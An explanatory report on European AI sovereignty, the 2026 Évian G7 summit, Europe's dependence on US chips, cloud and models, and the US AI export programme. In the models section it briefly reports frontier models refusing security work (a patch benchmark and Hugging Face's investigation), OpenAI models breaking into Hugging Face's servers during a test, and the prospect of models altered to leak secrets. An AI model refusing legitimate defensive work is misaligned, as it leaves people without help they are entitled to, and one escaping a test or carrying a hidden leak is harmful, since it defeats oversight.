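# European AI sovereignty and the transatlantic dispute at the 2026 Évian G7 summit

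## The Évian summit and what the allies disagreed about

AI sovereignty is a state's or region's ability to decide for itself how people build, run and use artificial intelligence on its territory. The European Union and several of its members have made it a policy goal, chiefly because they depend on a handful of American companies for the technology. The leaders of the Group of Seven (G7) disagreed about this dependence when they met at Évian-les-Bains, France, from 15 to 17 June 2026. Three days before the summit, the US government had barred foreigners from two of the most capable AI models, and their developer had shut both down worldwide. The allies were already divided over how far to rely on American AI, but the order made the dispute urgent.

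### The summit

The G7 consists of the United States, Canada, Japan, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Italy, and the EU also takes part. Six of the seven first met in 1975, after the first oil crisis, and Canada joined a year later. The members produce more than $50 trillion a year, which Malay Mail (2026) puts at just under half the world economy. The group has no legal existence or permanent secretariat, as the French Foreign Ministry explains in *France’s action in the G7* (2026). Its declarations are not binding, and they can easily omit a subject that one large member refuses to discuss.

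France held the rotating presidency in 2026, so Emmanuel Macron hosted the summit. Donald Trump, Mark Carney of Canada, Friedrich Merz of Germany, Giorgia Meloni of Italy, Sanae Takaichi of Japan and Keir Starmer of the United Kingdom attended, with António Costa and Ursula von der Leyen for the EU. France also invited Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea as partner countries.

AI was a minor item on the official agenda. The French Foreign Ministry's *G7* (2026) lists the summit's priorities under seven headings, including economic imbalances, critical minerals and cancer, and the only digital one is protecting children online. AI did get its own session, the last of the summit. The G7 Research Group's *Program for the 2026 G7 Evian Summit* (2026) lists a working lunch on 17 June, two hours before the close, on the "safe, fast and efficient deployment" of AI.

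The lunch was only the second formal session that G7 leaders have held with business executives during a summit, after one with internet companies at Deauville in 2011, according to Kirton (2026) in *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance*. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had never before attended the same G7 summit, according to Behram (2026) in *The Company They Keep*. *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (Chan, 2026) lists the smaller laboratories whose heads also attended: Mistral of France, Cohere of Canada, Black Forest Labs of Germany, Domyn of Italy, Sakana AI of Japan and the British firm Synthesia. Bitter (2026), in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, interprets this spread as a sign that the other members wanted AI industries of their own. That may be so, but a host who simply wanted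 to keep all seven leaders content would probably have invited much the same companies.

AI had been on the G7's agenda for some years. In 2024, under Italy, the leaders adopted a scheme to certify developers that follow the group's code of conduct, known as the Hiroshima AI Process. In 2025, under Canada, they issued a statement about getting smaller businesses to adopt AI. This change of subject was part of a wider shift. *Présidence française du G7 filière numérique* (2026), the French government's press kit for a meeting of G7 digital ministers on 29 May 2026, acknowledges that countries could agree on AI safety in 2023 and 2024 and that international talks had since turned towards innovation. Security concerns then revived part of the safety discussion. Kirton writes that the release of Mythos, an Anthropic model, shocked every G7 leader because it showed how vulnerable their governments'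 and companies' computer systems were. A model that can find such weaknesses is useful to both attackers and defenders, so the allies had reason to want both rules for such models and access to them.

### What sovereignty means in practice

An AI service needs several layers of technology, together called the AI stack: chips, data centres and the power to run them, cloud services, models, and applications. Writers divide the layers differently. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, starts from a "five-layer cake" of energy, chips, infrastructure, models and applications, then argues that talent, capital and governance should be included too. A country can be strong in one layer and dependent on others for the next. France, for instance, has Mistral's models but runs much of its AI on foreign chips.

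A frontier model is one of the most capable at a given time, so a model can lose the title within months. Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and run the model on their own computers. Users can reach a closed model only through a service that its developer controls. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls open release "one-directional" because a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close one that is already out. Safety researchers see this as a hazard, but it is much of the appeal for buyers who fear losing a supplier. Open-weight models are often loosely called open source, although most developers keep back the training data and methods. The confusion was common enough that France drafted a shared vocabulary, which the G7's members approved, and warned of "open washing" by companies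 that claim more openness than they offer.

"Sovereignty" is an even looser term. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI), defines AI sovereignty as a state's capacity to make independent decisions about developing, deploying and governing AI within its jurisdiction. This definition doesn't specify how much a state must own to make those decisions. Stanford HAI's article *AI Sovereignty’s Definitional Dilemma* (2026) distinguishes "harder" notions, under which every component of the stack must be domestic, from "softer" ones, under which a government accepts dependence but keeps some leverage over it. The article judges the hard version unfeasible for most countries, but the soft version can give a government a false sense of security while the vendor keeps the real leverage. *Is AI sovereignty possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and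 colleagues, 2026) also treats sovereignty as a spectrum and distinguishes it from self-sufficiency.

Much of the confusion in the public debate comes from using the word "sovereignty" for three separate questions: where the data and machines are, whose law applies to them, and who can withdraw the service. Suppose a French hospital uses an American company's closed model to summarise patient records, and the company runs the model in a data centre in Paris. The records stay in France and are covered by French and EU law, but the US CLOUD Act of 2018 also applies. According to ActuIA, a French AI news site, the act lets American authorities demand data from companies under US jurisdiction even when the data are stored abroad. If the company stops offering the model, or the US government orders it to stop, the hospital must find another even though the model was hosted in Paris, because it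 has no copy of its own.

If a hospital ran an open-weight model on its own computers, nobody could take the downloaded copy away. The hospital would need its own machines and the staff to run them, though, and the chips would most likely be American designs.

Policies that fix one of these problems often leave the others unsolved. For example, *Sovereign AI* (2025) notes that rules requiring companies to store data domestically do not prevent foreign entities from accessing and managing it. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) similarly distinguishes legal sovereignty (jurisdiction and formal ownership) from operational sovereignty (what an operator can actually do with the system). A government can have a good deal of legal sovereignty but very little operational control. The Stanford researchers observe that the vagueness of the word "sovereignty" helped politicians rally broad support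 in earlier arguments about digital sovereignty, but that it more often produced debate than action.

### Earlier reasons for distrust

The legal problem in the hospital example had already come up in the French Senate. On 10 June 2025, a commission of inquiry into public procurement questioned Anton Carniaux, the director of public and legal affairs at Microsoft France (French Senate, *Convocation*, 2025). Senators asked him whether he could guarantee, under oath, that French citizens' data would never go to the American authorities without French consent. He could not, as both PPC Land and Heise's *Not sovereign* reported. The question concerned data that Microsoft handles under contracts with UGAP, the central purchasing body that serves French schools and town halls. According to ActuIA, the company said it would have to hand over data in response to a valid American judicial order, which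 is a narrower admission than saying that the American authorities can take data at will. The CLOUD Act had been public for seven years by then, but at the hearing a senior employee of the supplier confirmed its effect on the record.

France entrusted its national health data platform to Microsoft, and a National Assembly inquiry into digital dependence later condemned the choice. The inquiry held 45 hearings, according to the French National Assembly's *Compte rendu n° 47* (2026). Its report called the platform a failure on every count and found that France had only recently begun to move it elsewhere, according to Theatrum Belli's *Dépendances numériques*. The members contrasted this with the gendarmerie, which began switching to free software in the 2000s and still has Microsoft Office on fewer than 2 per cent of its workstations. The inquiry finished its work in July 2026, so the mood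 after the June order may have sharpened its language, but the arrangement it criticised predated the order.

The allies also had political disagreements. At the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, the United States and the United Kingdom declined to endorse a declaration on inclusive and ethical AI that 60 countries signed. In the Stanford researchers' view, Trump's "political posturing" at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026 fuelled the European debate. France had already begun to act on its doubts by then. According to CSET, Macron called in November 2025 for a European preference in public procurement and for sovereignty criteria in choosing the EU's AI "gigafactories", which are planned as very large computing centres. His government also began requiring civil servants to switch from Zoom and Microsoft Teams to a French video-conferencing system, according to Chan.

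No American supplier switched off a service in any of these episodes, so the risk of losing one altogether remained an inference. The episodes did give Europeans reason to worry about access to their data and about the reliability of the US government as a partner.

Governments outside Europe shared the worry. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank that keeps an index of sovereign AI projects, found that 16 governments were backing such projects in 2023. By mid-2026, 67 countries and the EU were doing so, though 40 per cent of the countries in the index were backing only one project.

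### Three plans in three days

In the first week of June 2026, three of the parties due at Évian published AI plans on successive days. Trump's executive order of 2 June set out security measures for the most advanced models without imposing mandatory rules on their developers. On 3 June the European Commission proposed its Tech Sovereignty package, which was meant to strengthen European chips and cloud computing and reduce reliance on American technology companies. Canada published a national strategy on 4 June that combined public investment in infrastructure with new alliances abroad.

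The journalist Mark Scott presented the three as competing visions in *G7 Summit Set to Kick Off Amidst Allies' Widening Rift*, an analysis published by Tech Policy Press on 12 June 2026. The order of 2 June deals mainly with security risks from American models, while the Commission and Canada were writing about industry, so it is not really a rival to the other two. The conflict Scott describes is clearer in another American policy, the promotion abroad of the "American AI stack", a package of US hardware and software that often comes with public financing. Washington wanted other countries to build on that package and keep Chinese products out, while the Commission and Canada wanted to rely on it less. When she presented the European proposals, von der Leyen said that Europe could not risk depending on others for the technology that keeps its hospitals running.

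Scott also pointed to several agreements that bypassed Washington. Canada and Germany had formed a "Sovereign Tech Alliance" earlier in the year, and in April Cohere announced it was buying the German company Aleph Alpha. On 10 June the EU announced closer work on AI with South Korea, and a day later its technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, was in Brazil to sign a digital partnership.

However, his evidence for a rift comes from the EU, France, Germany and Canada, and does not include Britain or Japan. The allies were less united than the term suggests. Britain, at least, is hard to place on either side, because it joined the United States in refusing to sign the Paris declaration but has also set up a Sovereign AI Unit with £500 million in backing.

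Scott predicted that French officials would play down the differences at the summit, that the leaders would talk mostly about economic benefits, and that any language on governing AI would probably be watered down, because the United States opposed multilateral agreements that might weaken its industrial lead. Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, similarly expected voluntary commitments, with young people's safety near the top. Scott contrasted this with the "relatively hard commitments" of two years earlier, but that phrase overstates what was agreed in 2024, when the leaders' main step on AI was to certify compliance with a voluntary code.

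The forecast held up fairly well on the public record. *Macron’s Evian summit shows the limits Trump places on the G7* (Chatham House, 2026), published two days after the summit closed, concludes that France built the agenda around subjects on which the United States would engage, and that the summit did not address stronger public guardrails on AI or many countries' wish for digital sovereignty. Leaving these subjects out goes somewhat further than the watering down that was forecast. Bitter judges the summit more favourably, finding that it made up in substance for its smaller share of digital commitments, but he is referring to cooperation on model evaluation and cybersecurity, while Chatham House was looking for regulation.

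Scott's article appeared on the day the US government issued its order against the two Anthropic models and does not mention the order, so the rift he described did not result from the cut-off. Canada's strategy was eight days old when Carney, on his way to Évian, told reporters that the order showed a need to "build out and diversify". Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Europe frets over American AI as the tech world descends on France* that Europeans had already been worried, but had now seen that an American decision could take away tools their companies were using.

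## Where Europe depends on the United States and China

A hospital that relied on a hosted American model would notice within minutes if its access were cut off. If Nvidia, the American company that designs most AI chips, stopped selling to Europe, the hospital might notice nothing for a year, because the chips already in European data centres would keep working. People debating sovereignty tend to group these two dependences together, although they call for different precautions. The risk at each layer of the AI stack depends on how soon a stoppage would hurt and what could replace the supplier, as well as on how much Europe buys abroad.

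Tanner and colleagues class the EU with the United States and China as one of three broad leaders, and find that its member states lead in every layer except computing hardware. But they scored countries on indicators such as how many large AI systems each had produced, which measure how active Europeans are in a layer, not who supplies most of what Europeans use. Their source for data centres also dates from May 2021.

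### Chips

The companies that supply most of the world's AI compute are all based outside Europe. Nvidia's chips provide over 60 per cent of it, according to Stanford HAI's AI Index. Google and Amazon supply much of the rest, and China's Huawei has a small but growing share. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures almost every leading AI chip.

Europe's great strength is in chipmaking equipment. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits on silicon. The Contrarian's *What Happens When Every Nation Has Its Own AI?* lists these machines, along with Japanese chemicals, among the bottlenecks in the supply chain. That gives Europe some bargaining power, but ASML sells to chip factories and could not supply replacement chips to a data-centre owner who lost access to Nvidia's. France also has a few young chip-design companies, including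 VSORA and Neurxcore, which CSET mentions. They would still need a manufacturer, almost certainly TSMC for a leading chip.

If American chips stopped arriving, the harm to Europe would build up slowly. Stanford HAI estimates that world AI compute has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If Europe added nothing to its late 2026 share of roughly 5 per cent while the world total kept growing at that pace, its share would fall to about 1.5 per cent after one year and below 0.5 per cent after two. Existing services would keep running, but European developers could not train much larger models, and companies that wanted to use more AI would run short of machines.

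Europe has few substitutes for Nvidia's chips. Nvidia's main rival, AMD, is also American, so an American ban would probably cover both. Huawei makes too few chips to fill the gap. In *Geopolitics of AI*, the research institute Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's output for 2026 will be less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's, measured in computing power. That share could be around 1 per cent by 2028 if Huawei cannot buy foreign memory chips. Chinese companies would also want most of what Huawei made. Unlike an American ban, an interruption in Taiwan, through war or an earthquake, would cut off American companies as well, so Europe would suffer a shortage but would not necessarily fall further behind.

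Europe depends on China in this layer mostly for components and raw materials. China accounts for 18 per cent of the world's AI-related exports and Taiwan for 12 per cent, according to Allianz Trade's *AI is rewiring global trade*. This category is very broad. It was worth $3.8 trillion in 2025, and about three-quarters of it is parts for other products. DGAP, a German foreign-policy institute, counts only computing hardware and puts China's exports at €206.5 billion in 2025, up 43.5 per cent from 2021. Both figures cover worldwide sales, so Europe's own reliance could be higher or lower.

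China has also used its position in raw materials. In April and October 2025 it extended its export controls on rare earths, a group of metals used in electronics and magnets. Portulans Institute's *Programmable Sovereignty* notes that the new rules required licences even for foreign-made products with traces of Chinese material. In Osmonbekov (2026), *‘Making China the elephant in the room’*, Matt Pearl of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, said that suddenly losing Chinese minerals would be "pretty catastrophic" for Europe. He thought much the same of losing American models. He was talking about green industry as well as AI. In AI, a mineral shortage would affect equipment makers first and users much later, because a finished chip needs no more rare earths.

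### Data centres and power

CSET puts the American share of the world's AI compute at 75 per cent and the Chinese share at 15 per cent. Epoch AI estimated the same shares for May 2025 by adding up the performance of clusters of GPUs, the chips most used for AI, in each country. Germany, Japan and France, which used to rank high in scientific supercomputing, had only marginal shares.

In October 2026 Epoch AI used customs records to estimate that 72 per cent of the AI compute sold since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself. China's share is a third lower than in the estimate from 17 months earlier, but the two figures are not directly comparable. The earlier estimate came from a list of known clusters, while the later one came from trade data, which can miss smuggled chips. Epoch AI elsewhere estimates that smuggled chips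 make up roughly a third of China's total. Both methods put the United States at nearly three-quarters.

Europe has about 5 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Nvidia CEO Encourages Europe's Lagging AI Sector, Encourages Data Center Buildout* (2026), an Associated Press story from 23 October. All the major AI data centres that companies and governments have publicly reported in Europe appear to have less computing power combined than the single site Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana (Carnegie Endowment, 2026).

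Even 5 per cent probably overstates what Europeans control, because the figure counts machines located in Europe regardless of who owns them. Epoch AI found from records of chip purchases that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Several of these companies run large data centres in Europe.

European capacity is growing quickly from this low base. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that Europe will have about 2 gigawatts of AI data centres by the end of 2026 and almost 21 by 2031. Most of today's capacity is in the Nordic countries, but France would have 37 per cent of the European total by 2031. The forecast draws on a database of known and announced sites of at least 10 megawatts. It assumes that developers will build most of what they have announced, but the electricity supply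 may limit how much they can build.

Kapoor (2026) argues in *Europe’s AI Revolution Runs on Public Infrastructure* that the electricity grid is the real bottleneck. Data centres could account for about a tenth of the growth in EU electricity demand up to 2030, and they compete for grid connections with housing, industry and electric heating and transport. Kapoor gives the example of a planned German data centre that will use as much power as 600,000 households but employ only around 120 people, so a town council may question what it would gain by approving such a site. The EU is setting up 19 "AI Factories" at its public supercomputing centres, but the EU and its member states expect to spend only about €10 billion on these and on supercomputers between 2021 and 2027.

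No foreign government can take away a data centre in Finland or the power lines that feed it. Service could be disrupted slowly, through the supply of chips, or overnight, if an American owner had to refuse European customers. A user's exposure therefore depends mostly on who runs the machines, which is part of the cloud layer.

### Cloud services

Cloud companies rent out computing power and storage, so most organisations that use AI never buy a chip. The best-known figures on this market, now somewhat old, come from Synergy Research Group's *European Cloud Providers’ Local Market Share Now Holds Steady at 15%* (2025). Cloud services in Europe brought in €61 billion in 2024, of which Amazon, Microsoft and Google had 70 per cent. European providers had 15 per cent, and the largest of them, SAP and Deutsche Telekom, had 2 per cent each. The European share fell from 29 per cent in 2017 to 15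 per cent by 2022 and has stayed roughly there since. European providers' revenue more than tripled over this period, but the market grew sixfold.

These figures cover all cloud services, including storage and web hosting, so the split for AI work alone could differ. Copenhagen Economics' *Cloud sector Brief* (2026) still cited the 15 per cent figure in June 2026.

A cloud stoppage would cause immediate harm and disrupt more services than losing a model would, because a hospital or ministry may keep its records, email and internal software with the same supplier. Copenhagen Economics counts 66 European suppliers, and the European Central Bank chose one of the larger ones, OVHcloud of France, for its digital euro project, as Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues (2026) note in *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*. But to take over everything their three American competitors now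 sell in Europe, European providers would have to increase their revenue more than fivefold. They would need chips and grid connections, and customers would have to rewrite software that relies on features particular to one American cloud.

Some customers have started to move to local providers without waiting for an emergency. The research company Gartner (2026) forecast in February that worldwide spending on "sovereign" cloud infrastructure would reach $80 billion in 2026, up from $59 billion a year earlier. It expected this spending to shift 20 per cent of current workloads from global to local providers, which would leave most workloads with the global ones.

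### Models

The highest-scoring models in late 2026 are American and closed. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, published version 5 of its Intelligence Index on 27 October. The index combines nine tests of coding, science, office work and general knowledge. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 57 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon 50. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 46, though Moonshot had not yet released its weights.

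Europe's best general-purpose model is Mistral Large 4. The French company Mistral previewed it on 6 October and released the weights on 29 October. According to the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka, it scores 26.0 on version 5 of the index. That is less than half the leader's score.

Mistral's Large 4 scored higher on the previous version of the Artificial Analysis index. Downing (2026), in *Mistral's new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*, reported that the preview scored 38 when the leaders had 53. That made it the best model from outside the United States and China, but it trailed open models from the Chinese companies Xiaomi, Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek. The lower score on the new index does not mean that the model got worse, because Artificial Analysis had replaced several tests with harder ones and kept more of the questions private. These changes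 also widened the gap between the best closed and the best open-weight models from 3 points to 12.

Mistral's own figures are more flattering. Three more weeks of training after the preview raised Large 4's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, from 28 to 41 per cent, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*. That ties it with Z.ai's GLM-5.3, while Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9 per cent. Mistral also says that Large 4 narrowly leads all open models on a separate coding index. Raschka lists a lower coding score for Large 4 on version 5, 18.9, but only two-fifths of that score comes from Terminal-Bench. The rest comes from a private test of whether the person in charge of a software project would accept the model's changes, and Large 4 evidently does much worse on it.

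Mistral's best claim is in cybersecurity. It reports that Large 4 scored 82 per cent, the highest of any model, on a test that requires reproducing a real software flaw and then patching it. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored near zero because they refused the task, so the result is weak evidence of which model is more skilled. But a security team in the middle of an attack may care more about whether the model will help.

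Mistral trained Large 4 in its own European data centres, on 3,800 chips designed by the American company Nvidia. Nolan reports that the cluster draws 10 megawatts. That is about half a per cent of the AI capacity Europe is likely to have by the end of 2026. Using so little compute reflects well on Mistral's engineers, but it also suggests that Europe's scarce compute is spread thinly or being used for other work.

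Germany's Black Forest Labs specialises in image-generation models and competes internationally in that market, but its image generators cannot replace a model that writes software or summarises patient records.

Users of a hosted model lose access as soon as it is withdrawn. In June, users of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lost access for nearly three weeks. If only one developer is affected, its customers can switch to another American model of similar quality, and many could do so within days. If Washington restricted all the leading American developers, Europeans would have to fall back on open-weight models. CSET says that nine of the top ten open-weight models by quality are Chinese.

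Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models, had to make a similar switch in July, though for a different reason. After OpenAI models broke into its servers during a test, its staff tried to investigate with Anthropic's models. Those models refused much of the work on safety grounds, according to Nolan, so the team turned to an open model from Z.ai.

Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, told Nolan that Chinese models might become subject to export controls, and that somebody could alter a model to leak a company's secrets. Mistral sells competing models, so Stock has an interest in raising these concerns, but a buyer can't easily rule out hidden behaviour by inspecting a model's weights. Export controls would matter less to a company that had already downloaded a model, since its copy would only fall behind as newer ones came out. For now, a European company that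 wants an open model close in quality to the American ones usually chooses a Chinese one. Large 4 is a European option for coding and security work, but it is weaker in other areas.

### Applications

Applications are the programs people use, such as chatbots, coding assistants and software that drafts a doctor's letters. Europe is better placed here. The German company SAP is one of the world's largest makers of business software, and Tanner and colleagues count applications among the EU's strengths. Market shares are hard to compare because the category ranges from video calls to hospital records, and more and more ordinary software contains some AI.

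European ownership of an application offers limited protection, however. A German program that sends every request to an American model stops working properly when the model does. How long the disruption lasts depends on how the developer built the program. One designed to work with several models might only get a little worse for a while, but one tuned and tested for a single model would need more time, particularly in medicine or banking, where somebody has to check the replacement before using it. Stock says that customers in finance, manufacturing and healthcare now ask for "business continuity" before anything else.

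Users can usually replace the application itself if they have some notice. A video-call program, like those the French civil service is dropping, is one of the easier applications to replace. An office suite that holds 20 years of documents and spreadsheets is much harder.

### "Sovereign" products from American companies

American suppliers sell products meant to satisfy the demand for independence. In July 2026, Meinhardt and her colleagues at Stanford HAI published a survey of such products from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon Web Services (AWS) and OpenAI. They conclude that the products give customers more say over where data and machines are located and, in some cases, over whose law applies. But the products "often reconfigure, rather than eliminate, dependence" on the companies that sell them, because American companies still control the underlying technology.

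The cloud products differ in the protection they offer. In the simplest kind, the American company still runs everything but adds software controls. With Microsoft's Sovereign Public Cloud, for example, customers can hold their encryption keys elsewhere so that Microsoft cannot read their data. This helps protect privacy but does not keep the service running. Microsoft and AWS have promised to go to court against any order to suspend their services in Europe, which Meinhardt and colleagues interpret as an implicit admission that American law still applies to them.

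Other products put a European company in charge. S3NS, majority-owned by the French defence company Thales, runs a cloud built on Google's technology, and Bleu, a French joint venture, runs one built on Microsoft's. This is meant to block American demands for data, since the operators are French and answer to French courts. AWS's European Sovereign Cloud is physically separate from the company's other systems and only staff living in the EU operate it, but AWS owns it outright through German subsidiaries, so the legal protection is weaker.

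Armies and intelligence agencies can go further and buy systems with no connection to the supplier's network, which should keep working if the supplier disappears. Meinhardt and colleagues question how isolated some of these systems are, and say many European defence agencies may still be exposed to a "kill switch".

A partner-run or disconnected cloud gives the customer time to move if the American supplier is cut off. If Google or Microsoft had to stop working with a French operator, the operator would lose updates and support but would still have the machines and a copy of the software. The service would probably keep running for some time, though it would become less secure.

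Nvidia sells governments and telecoms companies complete computing centres that it calls "AI factories", which are unrelated to the EU programme of the same name. Meinhardt and colleagues found them in 25 countries. Sovereign AI reportedly brings in about $30 billion, or 14 per cent of Nvidia's revenue. Buyers own the hardware and can keep using it, but switching to another chipmaker would mean rewriting a lot of software, so they are likely to buy from Nvidia again.

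OpenAI gives up the least control. Its OpenAI for Countries programme, which had 18 projects under way in June 2026, adapts the company's models to local languages and helps arrange data centres that can run them inside the country. Partners cannot inspect or change the models themselves. They also depend on the company's plans. OpenAI shelved its Stargate data-centre project in Britain, for example, although no government had ordered it to.

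### The layers compared

The table shows Europe's dependence in late 2026. The last column is a judgement of how much harm a complete stoppage by the main supplier would do, and a partial stoppage would do less.

| Layer | Main supplier | European share | Speed of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia (US) | Very small for AI chips | Slow: existing chips keep working, but Europe falls behind within a year or two |
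| Chip manufacture | TSMC (Taiwan) | Almost none for leading AI chips, though ASML makes essential machines | Slow, and the United States would suffer too |
| Data centres and power | Local grids, with many sites under American ownership | About 5% of world AI computing capacity, according to Broadband Breakfast, October 2026 | Slow if chips stop; immediate if an American owner refuses service |
| Cloud services | Amazon, Microsoft and Google (US) | 15% of revenue in Europe, according to Synergy Research Group, July 2025 | Immediate, with a long and costly move to replacements |
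| Models | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google (US); Chinese companies for open weights | No comparable market share; Mistral Large 4 scores 26 against 58 for the leader on the October 2026 index | Immediate for hosted models; slow for downloaded ones |
| Applications | Mixed, with strong European companies | No comparable figure | Immediate where the program relies on one hosted model; otherwise gradual |

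## The American plan: exporting US technology and avoiding binding rules

The US government is trying to deepen the dependence that worries European governments. Its reason, according to the White House's *AI Action Plan* page, is that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and become richer and safer as a result. American officials have therefore tried to keep developers free of binding rules and to persuade other countries to buy American products. But they also want to control who can have those products, which makes the products harder to sell.

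### The order of 2 June

Trump first planned to sign an order on AI security in May 2026. The White House had already invited AI executives when he abruptly called off the signing, according to Lennett (2026) in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. The accounting firm EY writes that officials and companies had worried about the order's effect on innovation. In *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*, binarybreakaway (2026) quotes Trump as saying on 21 May that he didn't want to do anything "that's going to get in the way of that lead".

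Twelve days later, he signed an order that Lennett calls nearly identical to the shelved draft. But at some point the drafters had made an important concession. SiliconANGLE (2026), citing Politico, reports that the original draft called on developers to give the government access to certain models up to 90 days before release. The signed version shortened this to 30 days.

Most of the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* concerns defending computer systems. Trump gave the Department of War (formerly Defense) and the committee responsible for national security systems 30 days to prioritise cyber defence. The federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, had the same 30 days to issue binding directives to civilian agencies. It also had to help state authorities and operators of critical infrastructure, such as rural hospitals and community banks, obtain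 defensive tools. The Treasury had to set up a clearinghouse where AI companies and infrastructure operators could coordinate finding software flaws and releasing patches. Smaller provisions cover grants for AI tools that find vulnerabilities and hiring more cybersecurity specialists.

These duties bind only the agencies, and developers' participation under the order is voluntary. The agencies had until 1 August to devise classified tests of how well a model can find and exploit software flaws, and to set the level at which it counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, and a developer can ask whether a model it is still building does. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners". The developer can also help choose those partners, who get early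 access to protect critical infrastructure.

The order doesn't define trusted partners or say whether they can include foreign organisations, so this was still unclear when the leaders met at Évian. The tests are also narrow, so a model that could help somebody make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would fall outside the framework.

Voluntary access predated the order. EY notes that the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, CAISI, had announced agreements with several leading developers on 5 May. The order extended this arrangement to the security agencies and set a procedure for it.

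Under one clause of the order, nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence for developing or releasing a model. The clause limits only what agencies can do under that section, so it doesn't rule out licences under other powers. A later clause preserves every power agencies already have by law, including export control. The government therefore did not breach the text of the order when it barred foreigners from two Anthropic models ten days later.

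The last substantive provision directs the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. It relies on existing laws against hacking and fraud, so it adds no liability for the companies that build the models.

According to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order is meant to strengthen cybersecurity and keep the United States the global leader in AI. These aims are reasonably compatible, because a developer that takes part loses a month at most, while American agencies and infrastructure operators get time to fix flaws before attackers have a model that can find them. But a developer in a hurry can decline, and officials might then not see a dangerous model until its public release.

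### The case against multilateral rules

The administration had already set out its objections to international AI rules in its July 2025 action plan, reproduced in an online archive as AGORA's *Winning the Race* (2025). The plan lists the G7 among the bodies that have proposed AI governance frameworks. It supports cooperation between like-minded countries, but states that too many of these efforts have favoured burdensome regulation or vague codes of conduct at odds with American values. It also states that Chinese companies have tried to shape international standards on facial recognition and surveillance.

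The best argument for this position is that a rule covering only the most capable models would mainly restrict American companies, which make nearly all the highest-scoring ones. If China stayed out of the agreement, or signed it and cheated, the rule would slow the United States and help its closest rival. American officials who believe their country's lead is a matter of months have reason to worry about even a short delay.

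This argument applies to some rules more than others. An American developer could lose much of its lead if it had to hold back a model until several governments approved it, but it would lose very little by having to report serious incidents. The G7's existing code of conduct is voluntary, so it is unlikely to have slowed any developer that did not want to slow down.

The administration also has a less defensive motive for avoiding binding rules. It expects the US to have the largest AI ecosystem, and if the country with the largest ecosystem sets the standards anyway, the US gains little by negotiating them in advance. Europeans find this motive harder to accept, because they would share the risks of American models with little say over how developers manage them.

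### Selling the American AI stack

Trump ordered the creation of an export programme on 23 July 2025, and the Commerce Department launched it that October, according to the law firm Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Launches American AI Exports Program*. On 29 September 2026, Trump signed an order replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official usage, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), so the American AI Exports Program is now the American SI Exports Program.

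The programme works like a catalogue. Groups of companies put together packages, the Commerce Department chooses which ones to endorse, and American diplomats offer those to foreign governments and businesses. The rules are in the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026), which invited applications from 1 April to 30 June. Each group needs a lead company that is based in the United States and has no foreign parent. Its package must cover five layers:

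- chips, servers, cloud services and other infrastructure
- systems for preparing and labelling data
- AI models
- security
- applications for particular uses, such as healthcare or government administration

The department presumes that a package meets its test for American content if at least 51 per cent of its hardware, by value, comes from the United States, but a package that falls short can still qualify. The company that owns the model must normally be at least 51 per cent American-owned. No member, subcontractor or local partner may come from a "country of concern", a legal category that includes China. The department also will not endorse a package containing a Chinese open-weight model.

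European companies can take part on limited terms. In exceptional cases, the department may let a foreign "national champion" supply the models or most of the hardware, but only in a package for its own country. Mistral could therefore supply the model in a package for France but not, as a national champion, in one for Germany. Open-weight models can also qualify if an American company adapts, secures and supports them. An American company could probably offer Mistral Large 4 to German customers this way, and it would then control the service.

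The public finance is less generous than the official language suggests. Applicants can say what support would be useful, such as direct loans, loan guarantees, equity investment and political risk insurance, but an endorsement guarantees none of it. An endorsement brings faster export-licence reviews, introductions to foreign officials and priority referrals to federal lenders, which still apply their own rules.

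The department still received 78 applications, according to a July statement from the International Trade Administration (2026). It had planned to decide on each application within 60 days of finding it complete, but did not name the first 33 groups until 16 November. Nineteen companies lead these groups, including Microsoft, IBM and Snowflake, as Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs* (2026) reports.

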